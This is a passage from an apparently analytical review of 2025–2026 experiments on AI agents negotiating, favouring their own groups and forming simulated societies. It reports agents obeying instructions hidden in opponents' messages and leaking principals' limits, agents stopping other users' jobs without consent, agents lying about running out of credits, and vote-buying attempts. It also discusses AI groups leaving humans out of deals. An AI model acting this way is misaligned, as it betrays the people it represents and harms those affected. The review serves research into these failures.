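People may also be unwilling to let an agent bargain freely. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Chips were worth different amounts to different players, so good trades benefited both sides. Each person played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an adviser, it suggested a move that the player could change; as a coach, it commented on the player's own plan; and as a delegate, it moved without asking. Players could decline the help on any turn.

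When asked which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44 per cent of participants chose the adviser and 19 per cent the delegate. But groups did best with delegates. In an earlier study, people without AI had achieved 53.7 per cent of the possible gain. Access to delegates added 8.4 percentage points, a coach 2.6 and an adviser 0.6. The gain from delegates is only suggestive, as it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10).

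Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players changed 29 per cent of the offers that the adviser drafted for them, more often making them smaller than larger. Only about 30 per cent changed their offer after hearing from the coach. This explanation is incomplete because completed trades that began with an AI offer were worth almost as much in adviser games (3.20) as in delegate games (3.29). The gap was larger for trades that people proposed without help, which were worth 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. Delegates may have improved the bargaining for everyone, or better bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves when the only alternative was to give up control.

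### What the agent knows and how well it bargains

A delegate that never asks questions has to work from what its principal told it beforehand. In the office marketplace that Anthropic set up, each person's agent learned their wishes in an interview of less than ten minutes. One agent judged its principal's taste very well but did not know that the person already owned a snowboard, and it bought an identical one.

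Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured this problem in a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude about their reading for about five minutes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like. Each person also ranked ten books. The agents' rankings agreed with their principals' on 61 per cent of pairs of books, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their principals. When Anthropic reran the trading with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

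Results from the earlier marketplace support the same conclusion. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent. Yet people rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale.

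*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested agents in a bargaining game with a known equilibrium, a more exact standard than their principals' satisfaction. A buyer who knows the demand for a product negotiates a quantity and a payment with a seller who does not. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 9,840 negotiations against one another. They reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time and obtained 95.4 per cent of the largest possible joint profit, before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, when ideal players would need 1.25. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal, this slowness lost them 21 to 34 per cent of the possible profit, depending on the size of the reduction.

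The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2 per cent of the time. The middle group did so 0.6 per cent of the time, and the strongest never did. A principal with a weak agent could prevent most of these errors by using a simple program to check each contract for losses before it takes effect.

A stronger model did not always get the better deal. When two copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer received 40 per cent of the profit on average with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen. These differences carried over to negotiations between companies' models, where the strongest Qwen model kept only 27 per cent as a seller. Liang and Xu also varied the cost of delay stated in each side's prompt, and both agents knew these figures. The figures accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in profit shares that the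 experiment's settings explained. A principal could therefore gain by telling its agent to be more patient than the principal really is, provided that the other side believes it. Aggressive instructions may have had only a weak effect in Anthropic's marketplace because they changed the agent's tone, whereas a stated cost of delay changes which offers are worth accepting.

### Loyalty to the principal

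An agent can get a good price and still fail its principal by revealing a secret or agreeing to something it had no authority to accept. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) turned duties that American law places on human agents into automatic tests. The agent had to respect the principal's limit, ask for approval when necessary and keep confidential facts private. In 1,764 scenarios, such as refund claims and private sales, it negotiated with a scripted opponent that used anything the agent revealed.

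The mandate had two thresholds. The agent could accept offers above the higher one on its own, had to ask the principal about offers between the two, and could never accept less than the lower one. In 30 per cent of the scenarios, the principal raised the lower threshold partway through the negotiation. In 10 per cent, no acceptable deal existed, so the right choice was to walk away.

Depending on the model, 17 models with publicly available weights ended 6 to 75 per cent of negotiations correctly and without a breach. A simple rule-based agent, written with some knowledge of how the test worked, did so in 92 per cent. Of the deals the models made, 48 per cent breached at least one duty. Depending on the model, agents revealed the principal's limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, and obeyed an instruction hidden in the opponent's message in 5 to 57 per cent of the cases that included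 one.

When Liu added one sentence to the rule-based agent's messages that revealed the limit, the agent's gain from bargaining fell from 70 per cent of the possible gain to nothing. This drop is partly a result of the design, since the scripted opponent always responded by offering exactly the limit, whereas real AI opponents often fail to exploit such information. The models also ran with their reasoning switched off or set low. Better instructions and a software guard did not help much on the one model Liu tested them on.

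### One agent for everyone, or one each

When several people share something, giving each their own representative can make the group worse off. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that served every user, called a coordinator, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The agents shared a computing budget, a queue for releasing software, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The table gives the results for two Claude models when team members could send messages. For the computing budget and the release queue, 100 per cent is the best possible result. For the clinic, it means that every urgent patient got an appointment in time and every patient who had to give up an appointment got another.

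| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did.

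The teams failed in different ways. With the computing budget, a smaller share of agents acted as teams grew. For Sonnet 5, the share fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Some agents that did act took more than their share. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because the agents sometimes cleared space for more valuable work. A high total score can therefore hide the harm to users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk.

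In the group orders, the request reached the agent that placed the final order in at least 94 per cent of cases. But it was in that agent's context at the time of ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent, because the agent often ordered before the message had arrived there. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages led to success in 73 per cent of the runs that Opus 5 teams had failed, compared with 46 per cent when those runs were just repeated. Letting only a lead agent place the order did no better than repeating the runs.

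A lead helped with the computing budget, as naming a safety lead did in the software teams. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. The clinic teams instead needed better instructions, such as never to send an urgent patient away without an appointment. With these, Opus 5 teams succeeded 95 per cent of the time, more often than the coordinator did without them. Messages between agents were not always useful in the clinic, where shared notes already contained much of the information. Opus 5 teams whose agents could not message one another scored 11.5 points higher than those whose agents could.

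Paliskara and colleagues measured success mainly by the group's total or by one user's request. These measures suit people who work for the same laboratory. If the users are rivals, some may prefer their own agent to a coordinator that might sacrifice their jobs for someone else's, even if the group's total is smaller.

### An ambassador between AI groups

None of these experiments had an AI ambassador negotiate with one AI group on behalf of another, so they give only indirect evidence about what could go wrong and what a group could do about it.

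An ambassador for ten thousand agents would lose almost nothing if one of them left. In the model of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, a shorter lock-in allows a larger constituency, so the group could protect itself by giving the ambassador a short term. The shortest useful term is one negotiation. The group could also agree to withdraw together. Copies of one model with the same instructions might find this easier than people do, because they are likely to reach the same decision. They would still need to find out what the ambassador had done, and the ambassador might be the only one that saw the talks.

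The group also has to decide how much to tell its ambassador. If it says too little, the ambassador may bargain well for the wrong things, as the agents in Project Swap sometimes did. But the ambassador may reveal anything it knows. A group that would settle for 45 units of compute could tell its ambassador to accept any offer of 60 or more and to ask about anything lower. The ambassador would not know the figure of 45, so it could not reveal it. It could still reveal the 60, as the agents in Liu's tests did with their higher threshold in up to 20 per cent of negotiations. Asking the group would also take time, and delay caused the largest losses in the negotiations that Liang and Xu studied.

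Some safeguards do not depend on the ambassador's judgement. A program could recalculate what a treaty is worth to the group before the treaty takes effect, and block any signature until the ambassador has read every message from the group's members. Safe Pareto improvements would need such checks too, since they work only if representatives carry out their new instructions.

The two groups could instead appoint a single agent to work out a deal for both. The coordinators' results suggest that this would waste less, and the agent would know what each side wanted without having to learn it by bargaining. But it would resemble a partial merger, and it would be just as hard to establish whose interests the agent really served. Inside one company, an operator could impose such an agent. Two independent groups would have to choose it together, and would probably bargain over its instructions through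 their own ambassadors, who would meet as equals. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), current agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, but struggle when they meet long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

A group with a weaker model might accept poor terms without noticing, as people did in Anthropic's marketplace. It could check for this by rerunning the negotiation many times with other models as its ambassador. If most of them got better terms, the group would have grounds to reject the treaty. The reruns would be informative only if the stand-in for the other side bargained much as the real one did, and the group would usually have to guess that side's private instructions.

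## Experiments on how agents treat other groups

A treaty between two AI groups will be harder to reach and easier to break if each group's members care less about outsiders than about one another. In the early 1970s the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues found that people favoured members of their own group even when they had been sorted on trivial grounds, such as which abstract painter they preferred. Researchers have since run versions of this "minimal group" experiment with AI agents.

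### What makes agents favour their own group

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, separated the effect of a group's label from that of its history. Eight agents with handles such as A1 formed two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. A log recorded each agent's group and the points it had given and received. Chen then had each agent make separate decisions under conditions that differed in one respect, such as whether the agent could see the log. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to the member of its own group minus the points it gave to the member of the other, so giving them 8 and 2 points counts as 6. The study covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

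In earlier experiments, agents gave away points that they could not keep. Under that rule, GPT-4.1 mini agents showed 6.2 points of favouritism when they saw only the labels, and ten rounds of history added just 0.4. When they could keep points, the labels alone produced 1.8 points of favouritism and history added 3.8. History also affected how agents treated labelled strangers who had never played with anyone.

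Chen replaced the real log with invented ones to find out what agents learned from the history. The table shows favouritism when giving had a cost and agents saw no labels when making the final choice. Negative numbers mean that agents favoured the other group's candidate.

| Model | Log shows each group favouring itself | Log shows equal splits | Log shows the agent's own group favouring the other | Each group favours itself, but this member was stingy and this outsider generous |
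|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Agents mostly did what they had seen their group do. All fifteen OpenAI models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. The last column shows what agents did when a group's habits conflicted with an individual's record. The stronger models rewarded the generous outsider, while the four smallest OpenAI models stuck with their own group. In the real games, GPT-6 Astra agents split their points equally in 590 of 592 decisions, so they saw almost only equal splits and continued them. When they were shown an invented log of favouritism, they took sides. The first few dealings between two AI groups could therefore matter a great deal,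 because later members may copy what is in the record.

The size of the effect depends on the wording of the task. A plain-prose version of the prompt removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect persisted in nine stronger models under all four wordings that Chen tried.

Chen's agents also judged a member that cheated separately from the rest of its group, which matters if a few agents break a treaty that their group has signed. When a member of an agent's own group cheated, agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave the cheat almost nothing but treated its uninvolved groupmates about as before. Some models gave an outsider who cheated 1 to 4.3 points less than a cheating member. In another test, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds. GPT-5.6 Terra agents later favoured their group by 2.3 points if nobody responded, 6.9 if the offenders returned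 the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. Public reprimands might also help a group whose members break a treaty, although Chen tested them only on victims inside the group.

### Factions among models from different companies

Labels can also divide agents that are supposed to work together. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave a shared task to groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes. In another, they voted to remove one another until only a few were left. No agent gained if a member of its own family won or survived.

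The researchers traced which agents adopted which others' votes, then measured how closely the resulting clusters matched the agents' model families on a scale from about 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In removal games with 12 agents, three from each of four families, the score was 0.05 when agents could not see the families and 0.62 when they could. When the researchers gave every agent a false family name, the clusters scored 0.58 against the false names and 0.03 against the true families. The agents also split along labels that were only colours. The division therefore came from the labels, not from similarities between the models.

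On average, visible labels led groups to use 30 per cent more rounds and 55 per cent more tokens (the units of text that models process), and lowered their success rate from 96 to 81 per cent. Factions also formed when groups answered difficult science questions, and labelled groups were about a tenth less likely to answer correctly.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents while a separate program keeps them for auditing. That could work inside one company but would be much harder between groups that have a treaty, because each side has to know which agents the treaty binds.

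### Humans as the other group

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, asked whether agents would favour other agents over people. They divided 64 agents into two groups and had them choose among 13 ways to split points between two others. In one set of options, option 1 gave a member of the agent's own group 18 points and an outsider 6, option 4 gave them 15 and 9, and option 7 gave them 12 each. The average choice was 4.2 when one recipient was a member and the other an outsider, and about 6.9 when both came from the same group, whether the agent's own or the other one.

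The researchers then told agents that everyone in the other group was human. The average rose to 6.7, and the favouritism disappeared. It returned when the researchers led agents to believe that the supposed humans were simulated. A false statement in the agent's description of itself lowered the average only slightly, to 6.4, but repeated doubts in its memory lowered it to 3.1. A filter that replaced unverified claims about identity with a note of uncertainty restored nearly equal splits, even when the researchers used both methods together.

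In this experiment, agents did not treat people worse when they believed they were dealing with people. The danger is that an agent might doubt a real person's claim to be human, which is hard to prove online.

The set-up also limits what the result shows about AI groups. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, and played middle-school pupils with ages and hobbies. They gave up nothing by favouring their own group. They were also told that their own results would depend on how others allocated points, which gave them a possible reason to support their group.

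Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, avoided the role-play by truthfully telling 12 models that they were AI. Each model saw seven others give the same wrong answer to a question. Models adopted that answer 13.3 per cent of the time when they knew nothing about the others, 17.4 per cent when the others were AI assistants and 11.8 per cent when the others were human. The difference between humans and unidentified others could easily be due to chance. The rate was 6.9 per cent when the others were another company's models and 4.2 per cent when they were a group with a different colour.

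These models trusted AI somewhat more than people, but they discounted other AI groups far more than they discounted people. Asking them to reason before answering removed most of the differences, which is somewhat reassuring for negotiations between groups, where an ambassador can usually take time to think. However, when a majority from the model's own group gave a wrong answer, adoption of that answer rose from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent if one outsider gave the correct answer. An AI group may therefore be slow to accept a correction from a rival, even an accurate one about a treaty both have signed.

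### Threats and rivalry

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, studied open hostility among 25 agents in a virtual town. The agents had human personalities, and each belonged to one of two arbitrary groups. Over three simulated days, the researchers kept telling some agents that the other group threatened their safety and resources, and others that it threatened their values and traditions. Some heard both messages, and some heard that there was no threat.

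In the researchers' statistical model, threats to safety and resources raised the rate of hostile actions about twice as strongly as threats to values did. Adding a threat to values made little difference when the agents already feared for their safety. If AI groups behave similarly, a treaty that guarantees each side's computing power would prevent more conflict than one that expresses respect for each other's goals.

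Hostility was lower in the hours after friendly contact between the groups. But the researchers did not assign contact at random, so the same circumstances may have produced both the contact and the drop in hostility. Hateful language did not lead to more hostile actions later. When the groups lived in separate neighbourhoods, hostility fell overall, but most of what remained came from the larger group.

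The agents could not discover that the other group was harmless, because the researchers kept repeating the threat. The researchers also chose a Mistral model because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 would not produce hostility in early tests. The experiment therefore gives a possible account of how fear turns into conflict, but no estimate of how often AI groups would fight.

A threat does not necessarily unite the group that faces it. Chen had one group exclude, blame and rob another for five rounds. Afterwards, victims on GPT-4o favoured their own group more, those on GPT-5.1 favoured it less, and there was no consistent effect across models. When a neutral third group was available, many victims left their group, and nearly all of those joined the neutral one. Every victim on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra gave up 3 of its 10 points to leave, although none on GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra had said it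 wanted to.

Rivalry between groups may also increase cooperation within them. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), six copies of a small model played the prisoner's dilemma in three kinds of tournament. The table shows how often they cooperated.

| Model | No teams | Two teams, matches against rivals only | Two teams, matches against rivals and teammates |
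|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the third tournament, mainly with their teammates. Tonini and Galke attribute this to rivalry combined with repeated play, in line with a theory about human cooperation. But the instructions in that tournament also told agents to maximise their team's score. Two teammates earn 6 points together if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do, so cooperating with a teammate always raises the team's score. An agent that followed its instructions would cooperate with teammates even if it had no rivals. A fourth tournament, with team scores but no opposing team, would show whether rivalry increases cooperation.

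### Role-play, training text or a stable disposition

An agent may favour its group because it is playing a role. This is most likely in the studies whose agents played schoolchildren and townspeople. Role-playing also seems to explain much of the effect of group labels when agents lose nothing by giving. When Chen deleted the sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way, the share of decisions that gave one candidate all ten points fell from over half to a quarter. When agents could keep points, it fell to zero.

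Models may also repeat what they have read, since their training text includes accounts of Tajfel's experiments. An agent reciting those results would favour its own group whatever the log contained. The invented logs rule this out, because agents favoured the other group when the logs showed their own group doing so. But models could still have learned from human writing to copy the people around them.

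Abdurahman and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside a model that is associated with hostility. Strengthening it raised the average hostility of the model's responses from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. This shows that the model can produce hostility, but not that it tends to do so when the pattern isn't strengthened.

Researchers testing for a stable disposition could combine the best features of these studies. They would tell agents truthfully what they are, shuffle the labels, make agents give something up to show favouritism, and give different agents opposite histories. They would then repeat the test with new wordings and an unfamiliar story. Any behaviour that stayed constant would be a good candidate for a disposition. The closest candidate in Chen's results is a reluctance to take sides. Claude Opus 5.5 agents copied their group's generosity towards outsiders but hardly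 copied its favouritism towards itself. However, Chen varied the wording only for the OpenAI models, not for Claude.

### The colonial analogy

In the debate about Dai's 2019 argument that AIs might coordinate easily, one participant compared humans to the peoples whom Europeans colonised. European powers often fought one another, yet they divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves fairly peacefully. A Native American who reasoned as Hanson did might have hoped that the rules that kept the peace among Europeans would also protect other nations that signed treaties with them, but those rules did not. AIs with different designs, goals and owners might likewise compete fiercely and still agree to leave humans out of their deals, as they do in their deal over outer space in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario.

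In these experiments, agents sometimes split points unequally, followed their own group's mistakes or formed factions. None of the experiments tested anything like a group signing a treaty that takes something from people.

The analogy doesn't depend on favouritism either. Suppose two AI groups and a group of humans are dividing 100 units of compute. If they fought, each AI group could secure 35 units and the humans 5. Even with no bias, the AI groups could offer the humans slightly more than 5 units and share the rest. The humans would get a larger share only if they became stronger or if at least one of the AI groups cared about them. Wang and colleagues' experiment is mildly encouraging on the second point, because agents divided points about equally with people who couldn't retaliate, although the agents gave up nothing by being fair.

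The colonial powers also differed from AIs in that the peoples they conquered had not built them and could not retrain them or shut them down. The analogy therefore applies best to a future in which humans have lost that control.

Godazgar and colleagues studied bias against AI with a game in which two players can shut out a third. The same game could test the analogy more directly. Researchers could give two of the places to AI agents with rival principals and describe the third player as human in some games and as AI in others. They could also vary whether an excluded player can make the others lose points. If the agents excluded only players who could not retaliate, whatever their label, power would explain the exclusion. If they excluded players described as human more often than equally powerful players described as AI, that would be evidence of bias against people.

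## Agent societies left to run

The experiments described so far gave agents one problem, such as sharing fish or points, and most ended after a few rounds. Other researchers put agents in a simulated world, keep them running for hours or days and watch which institutions appear.

Project Sid, which the company Altera AI ran in 2024, was an early large example of an agent society. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a four-hour run, or 12 days of game time, with large populations of agents in the video game Minecraft. The agents took up specialised roles, managed resources together and spread cultural norms, including a religion. But they all ran on one company's models, so the experiment could not show whether other models would have built a similar society. The agents also governed themselves through customs and had no votes that could permanently change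 the world.

### Five towns with the same rules

Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI built a simulated town to study both questions. They ran five versions for 15 days, each with the same ten roles, such as scientist, explorer and conflict mediator. Four versions each used a single model for all agents, and the fifth mixed those four models. Agents could visit more than 40 places, use over 120 tools and read real news. They constantly lost energy and needed credits to recharge. An agent whose energy reached zero died and left the simulation for good.

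Any agent could make a proposal at the town hall. A proposal could amend the constitution, add a tool, create an agent or permanently remove one. It passed once 70 per cent of all agents supported it, so in a town of ten the proposer needed six others. A separate language model then carried it out.

In the table, crimes are successful punches, thefts and arsons. The crime totals come from Emergence AI's own post, *Emergence World*, and most of the rest comes from the paper.

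| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Town hall votes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | A moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | The most of any town, about 55% in favour | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, within 4 days | 183 | Few | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | None | 0 |

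These figures are inconsistent both within and between sources. The company's post puts approval in the Grok and mixed towns between 55 and 85 per cent, whereas the paper describes Grok's as high and the mixed town's as close to gridlock. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes in the mixed town, not 352, and it gives one agent's arson count as 28 at one point and 56 at another. The press report *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) says Claude's agents cast 332 votes in favour, but that was the total number of votes, of which about 325 were in favour.

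Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and published one run they considered representative. They report that each town turned out broadly the same way every time, but do not give the range of the numbers. The difference between a town that survived and one that died out is therefore more reliable than the difference between 32 new articles and 15.

Crime did not determine which towns survived. GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes, but they neglected the actions they needed to stay alive. Gemini's town had the most crimes and lost no agents. Grok's town had roughly the same daily rate as Gemini's, about 46 crimes, but a lower total because it lasted only about four days.

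### What 98 per cent approval means

Emergence AI regards the voting in Claude's town as a rubber stamp because the approval rate was above the 55 to 85 per cent it considers healthy. The company chose that range itself, and the town's way of counting votes also raised the rate. A proposal passed automatically with its sixth supporting vote, so 58 successful proposals would need 348 votes, but the agents cast 332. Voting on most proposals probably ended as soon as the result was certain, and as many as three opponents of each proposal may never have voted.

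The agents had several reasons to agree. They were copies of one model, and they had to keep up a level of "influence", which rose when the town accepted their proposals. They therefore gained by proposing a lot and perhaps by supporting one another. On the first day they passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable, although the prompt had told them to weigh proposals critically and not to vote for everything.

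Researchers could tell consent from conformity by adding a few bad proposals, such as one that gives every credit to a single agent. If approval stayed near 98 per cent, the agents would be conforming. Language models can vote no, as Rehm's did on a law to exile a member immediately. It would also help to know whether the agents obeyed their 32 new articles, but Akkil and colleagues did not measure compliance.

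Claude's town had no crime but the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent told others it had no credits and would soon shut down, while the records showed it had some. There were seven such cases in the mixed town, four in Grok's town and three in Gemini's town. One lie to five listeners counts as five cases, so the number of separate schemes was much smaller. The comparison also favours the towns that died early, since their agents had less time to lie.

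Agents often tried to corrupt votes but rarely succeeded. Grok's agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all the towns, the researchers confirmed only two traded votes and no completed bribes. One of the two votes was traded for a payment that the recipient later returned.

### Tools, instructions and models

All five towns had the same tools and rules, so the differences between them come from the models and from chance. But the amount of crime also depends on what the researchers made possible. To create moral dilemmas, they gave agents tools for punching, stealing and burning buildings. In the prompt, they listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore influence, then warned that physical violence was criminal. They also told the conflict mediator to manufacture conflict and the intelligence specialist to take what it could.

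An agent that punched a neighbour may therefore have been following one part of its instructions at the expense of another. The experiment shows how four models handled that conflict, but not how much crime they would commit in a town whose designers had not suggested it. Rerunning the towns without those sentences would help to answer this. The models were also cheaper versions rather than their makers' best, and Grok ran with its reasoning switched off.

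The mixed town offers a better test of how agents affect each other. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown. One of the two Claude agents committed none. The other, Kade, committed three in 4,122 actions: one threat and two thefts, all against Flora, who had burned down Kade's home twice. In the all-Claude town, Kade committed no crimes.

Emergence AI concludes that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours. Kade's case may be an example, but it could equally be simple retaliation, and it is a single episode. The Grok agents showed a larger change in the other direction, with crimes making up 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Calmer neighbours may have restrained them. But Grok filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, so the two rates also cover different sets of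 roles. A fairer comparison would give each model the same roles in both towns.

Emergence AI reports that an agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described the vote in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The company presents this as voluntary self-termination. Rehm's experiments are a reason for caution about that interpretation, because most agents in those experiments accepted their own exile after a short note about duty.

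No town managed to create a new member. In the mixed town, the town hall recorded that a proposal to create an agent called Lux had been carried out, but Lux never appeared. The two Claude agents had already published a letter welcoming it. Even when the agents could vote to change their world, the result depended on an administrator they did not control.

### Leaders that nobody appointed

Unlike Emergence World, *TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, gave its agents no constitution or town hall. It placed 20 agents on a grid with scarce food, where each could live for at most 100 time steps. Agents could move, talk, give or take energy, produce offspring and leave written notes for others to find. Another language model then read the logs and labelled what had happened.

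The agents formed coalitions, divided up areas to search and wrote guides that later agents extended. Notes that set rules or claimed authority were the rarest kind. Late in one run, an agent wrote a plan for dominating the grid. Four steps later, another note ordered everyone to report to a particular square and warned that "non-compliance will be met with decisive action". Agents replied in other notes by declaring independence. Almost 200 steps after the first plan, a new note threatened to destroy anyone who collaborated without permission. No agent lived that long, so a later one must have taken up the claim to command. The notes show agents giving and rejecting orders, but not whether anyone obeyed.

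The researchers gave each of these agents random personality traits, including a score for dominance, which they added partly to offset the models' cooperative habits. Nobody told the agents to lead, but the design made some of them inclined to do so.

Written rules were not necessary for survival either. In one version, agents could write notes but not read them. Their groups had less shared memory and less division of labour, yet the populations lasted 2,251 steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the standard version. Perhaps the agents did better because they had less to read. Aggression and displays of dominance were most common when food was plentiful, and those populations lasted only 419 steps. The agents in that version also had longer memories, so the food may not have been the cause. Each version had only five runs, and the runs varied widely in length.

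*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal experiment on which agents gain authority when no office exists. It simulated 18 villagers, with two families of six and six people without relatives. In each of 30 rounds, the villagers formed communities, suggested who should do which work and then chose their own work freely. There were no votes or penalties. An agent's authority was measured by how far others adopted its suggestions.

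The agents with the most authority were those that made the most suggestions. Talking a lot, being rich and having close relationships had no reliable effect of their own. The link between suggestions and authority is partly built into the measure, because an agent that suggests nothing cannot have a suggestion adopted. Still, it is plausible that in a group without elections, whoever drafts the plans ends up running things. Families also kept largely to themselves. When everyone had the same skills, only 6.9 per cent of suggestions went from one family to the other.

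These leaders' authority depended heavily on the agents' design. Ji and colleagues made each agent assess others' emotions, judge their morals and update its sense of closeness to them. Without these steps, average authority fell by 70 per cent with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini and by 39 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The published comparison lists identical numbers for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini on four measures, including average authority. Two different models are very unlikely to produce identical results, so the finding may rest on fewer models than reported.

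### Governments on Moltbook

In a simulation, the designers decide what a vote can change. No one did this for Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, but its agents soon began to announce governments. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes the Claw Republic, a community with a manifesto, which a Claude agent founded as the "first government & society of molts". *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists several studies in which Moltbook agents proposed systems of government or founded religions.

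Astral Codex Ten's follow-up, *Moltbook*, suggests a good test for such announcements. If a religion on the site forbids its members to use tools on the Sabbath, the test is whether they stop. A government would pass a similar test if its laws changed what its citizens did.

The early evidence of governance in agent societies consists mostly of what agents wrote about it. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched the first nine days of posts and comments for keywords and found 99,952 mentions of governance, more than of any other social topic. They concluded that the agents had spontaneously developed governance within days, but a keyword search cannot distinguish a working council from a post about councils. Their other measurements suggest that there were few lasting groups to govern. Nearly half the communities died within an hour of their creation, and only 4.1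 per cent of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions.

Elections would also have been meaningless. The most popular post had 730,718 upvotes, although the data covered only 27,269 agents, and one agent published working code for casting many votes at once. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts controlling the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. With an average of 88 agents per account, one vote per agent would have given power to whoever registered the most agents.

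*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) followed the site for longer, until 9 March 2026, and collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. More than nine in ten authors never returned to discussions they had started. Only 1,084 comments received a downvote, so agents hardly ever used the simplest way to enforce a norm. An earlier study of 39,026 posts had found few toxic replies and inferred that the agents were regulating themselves, but there would also be few toxic replies if agents rarely answered each other at all.

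Cooperation was also weak. *Governance by Design* cites a success rate of 6.7 per cent on cooperative tasks. This is far below the 25 per cent it proposes as the level at which coordination could support institutions, though that threshold is a judgement.

### How much people had prompted

Lee and colleagues were right that Moltbook's public record does not show whether an agent or its owner was behind a post. Li tried to infer this from timing, since agents normally wake on a fixed schedule while people intervene at irregular times. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, scores about 0.25. Scores below 0.5 suggest an agent running on its own, and scores above 1 suggest a person stepping in.

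By this measure, 15.3 per cent of the agents looked autonomous and 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six themes that attracted worldwide attention, including claims of consciousness, the lobster religion Crustafarianism and manifestos against humanity, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. After a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours, owners had to reconnect their agents, and anti-human posts fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of the total.

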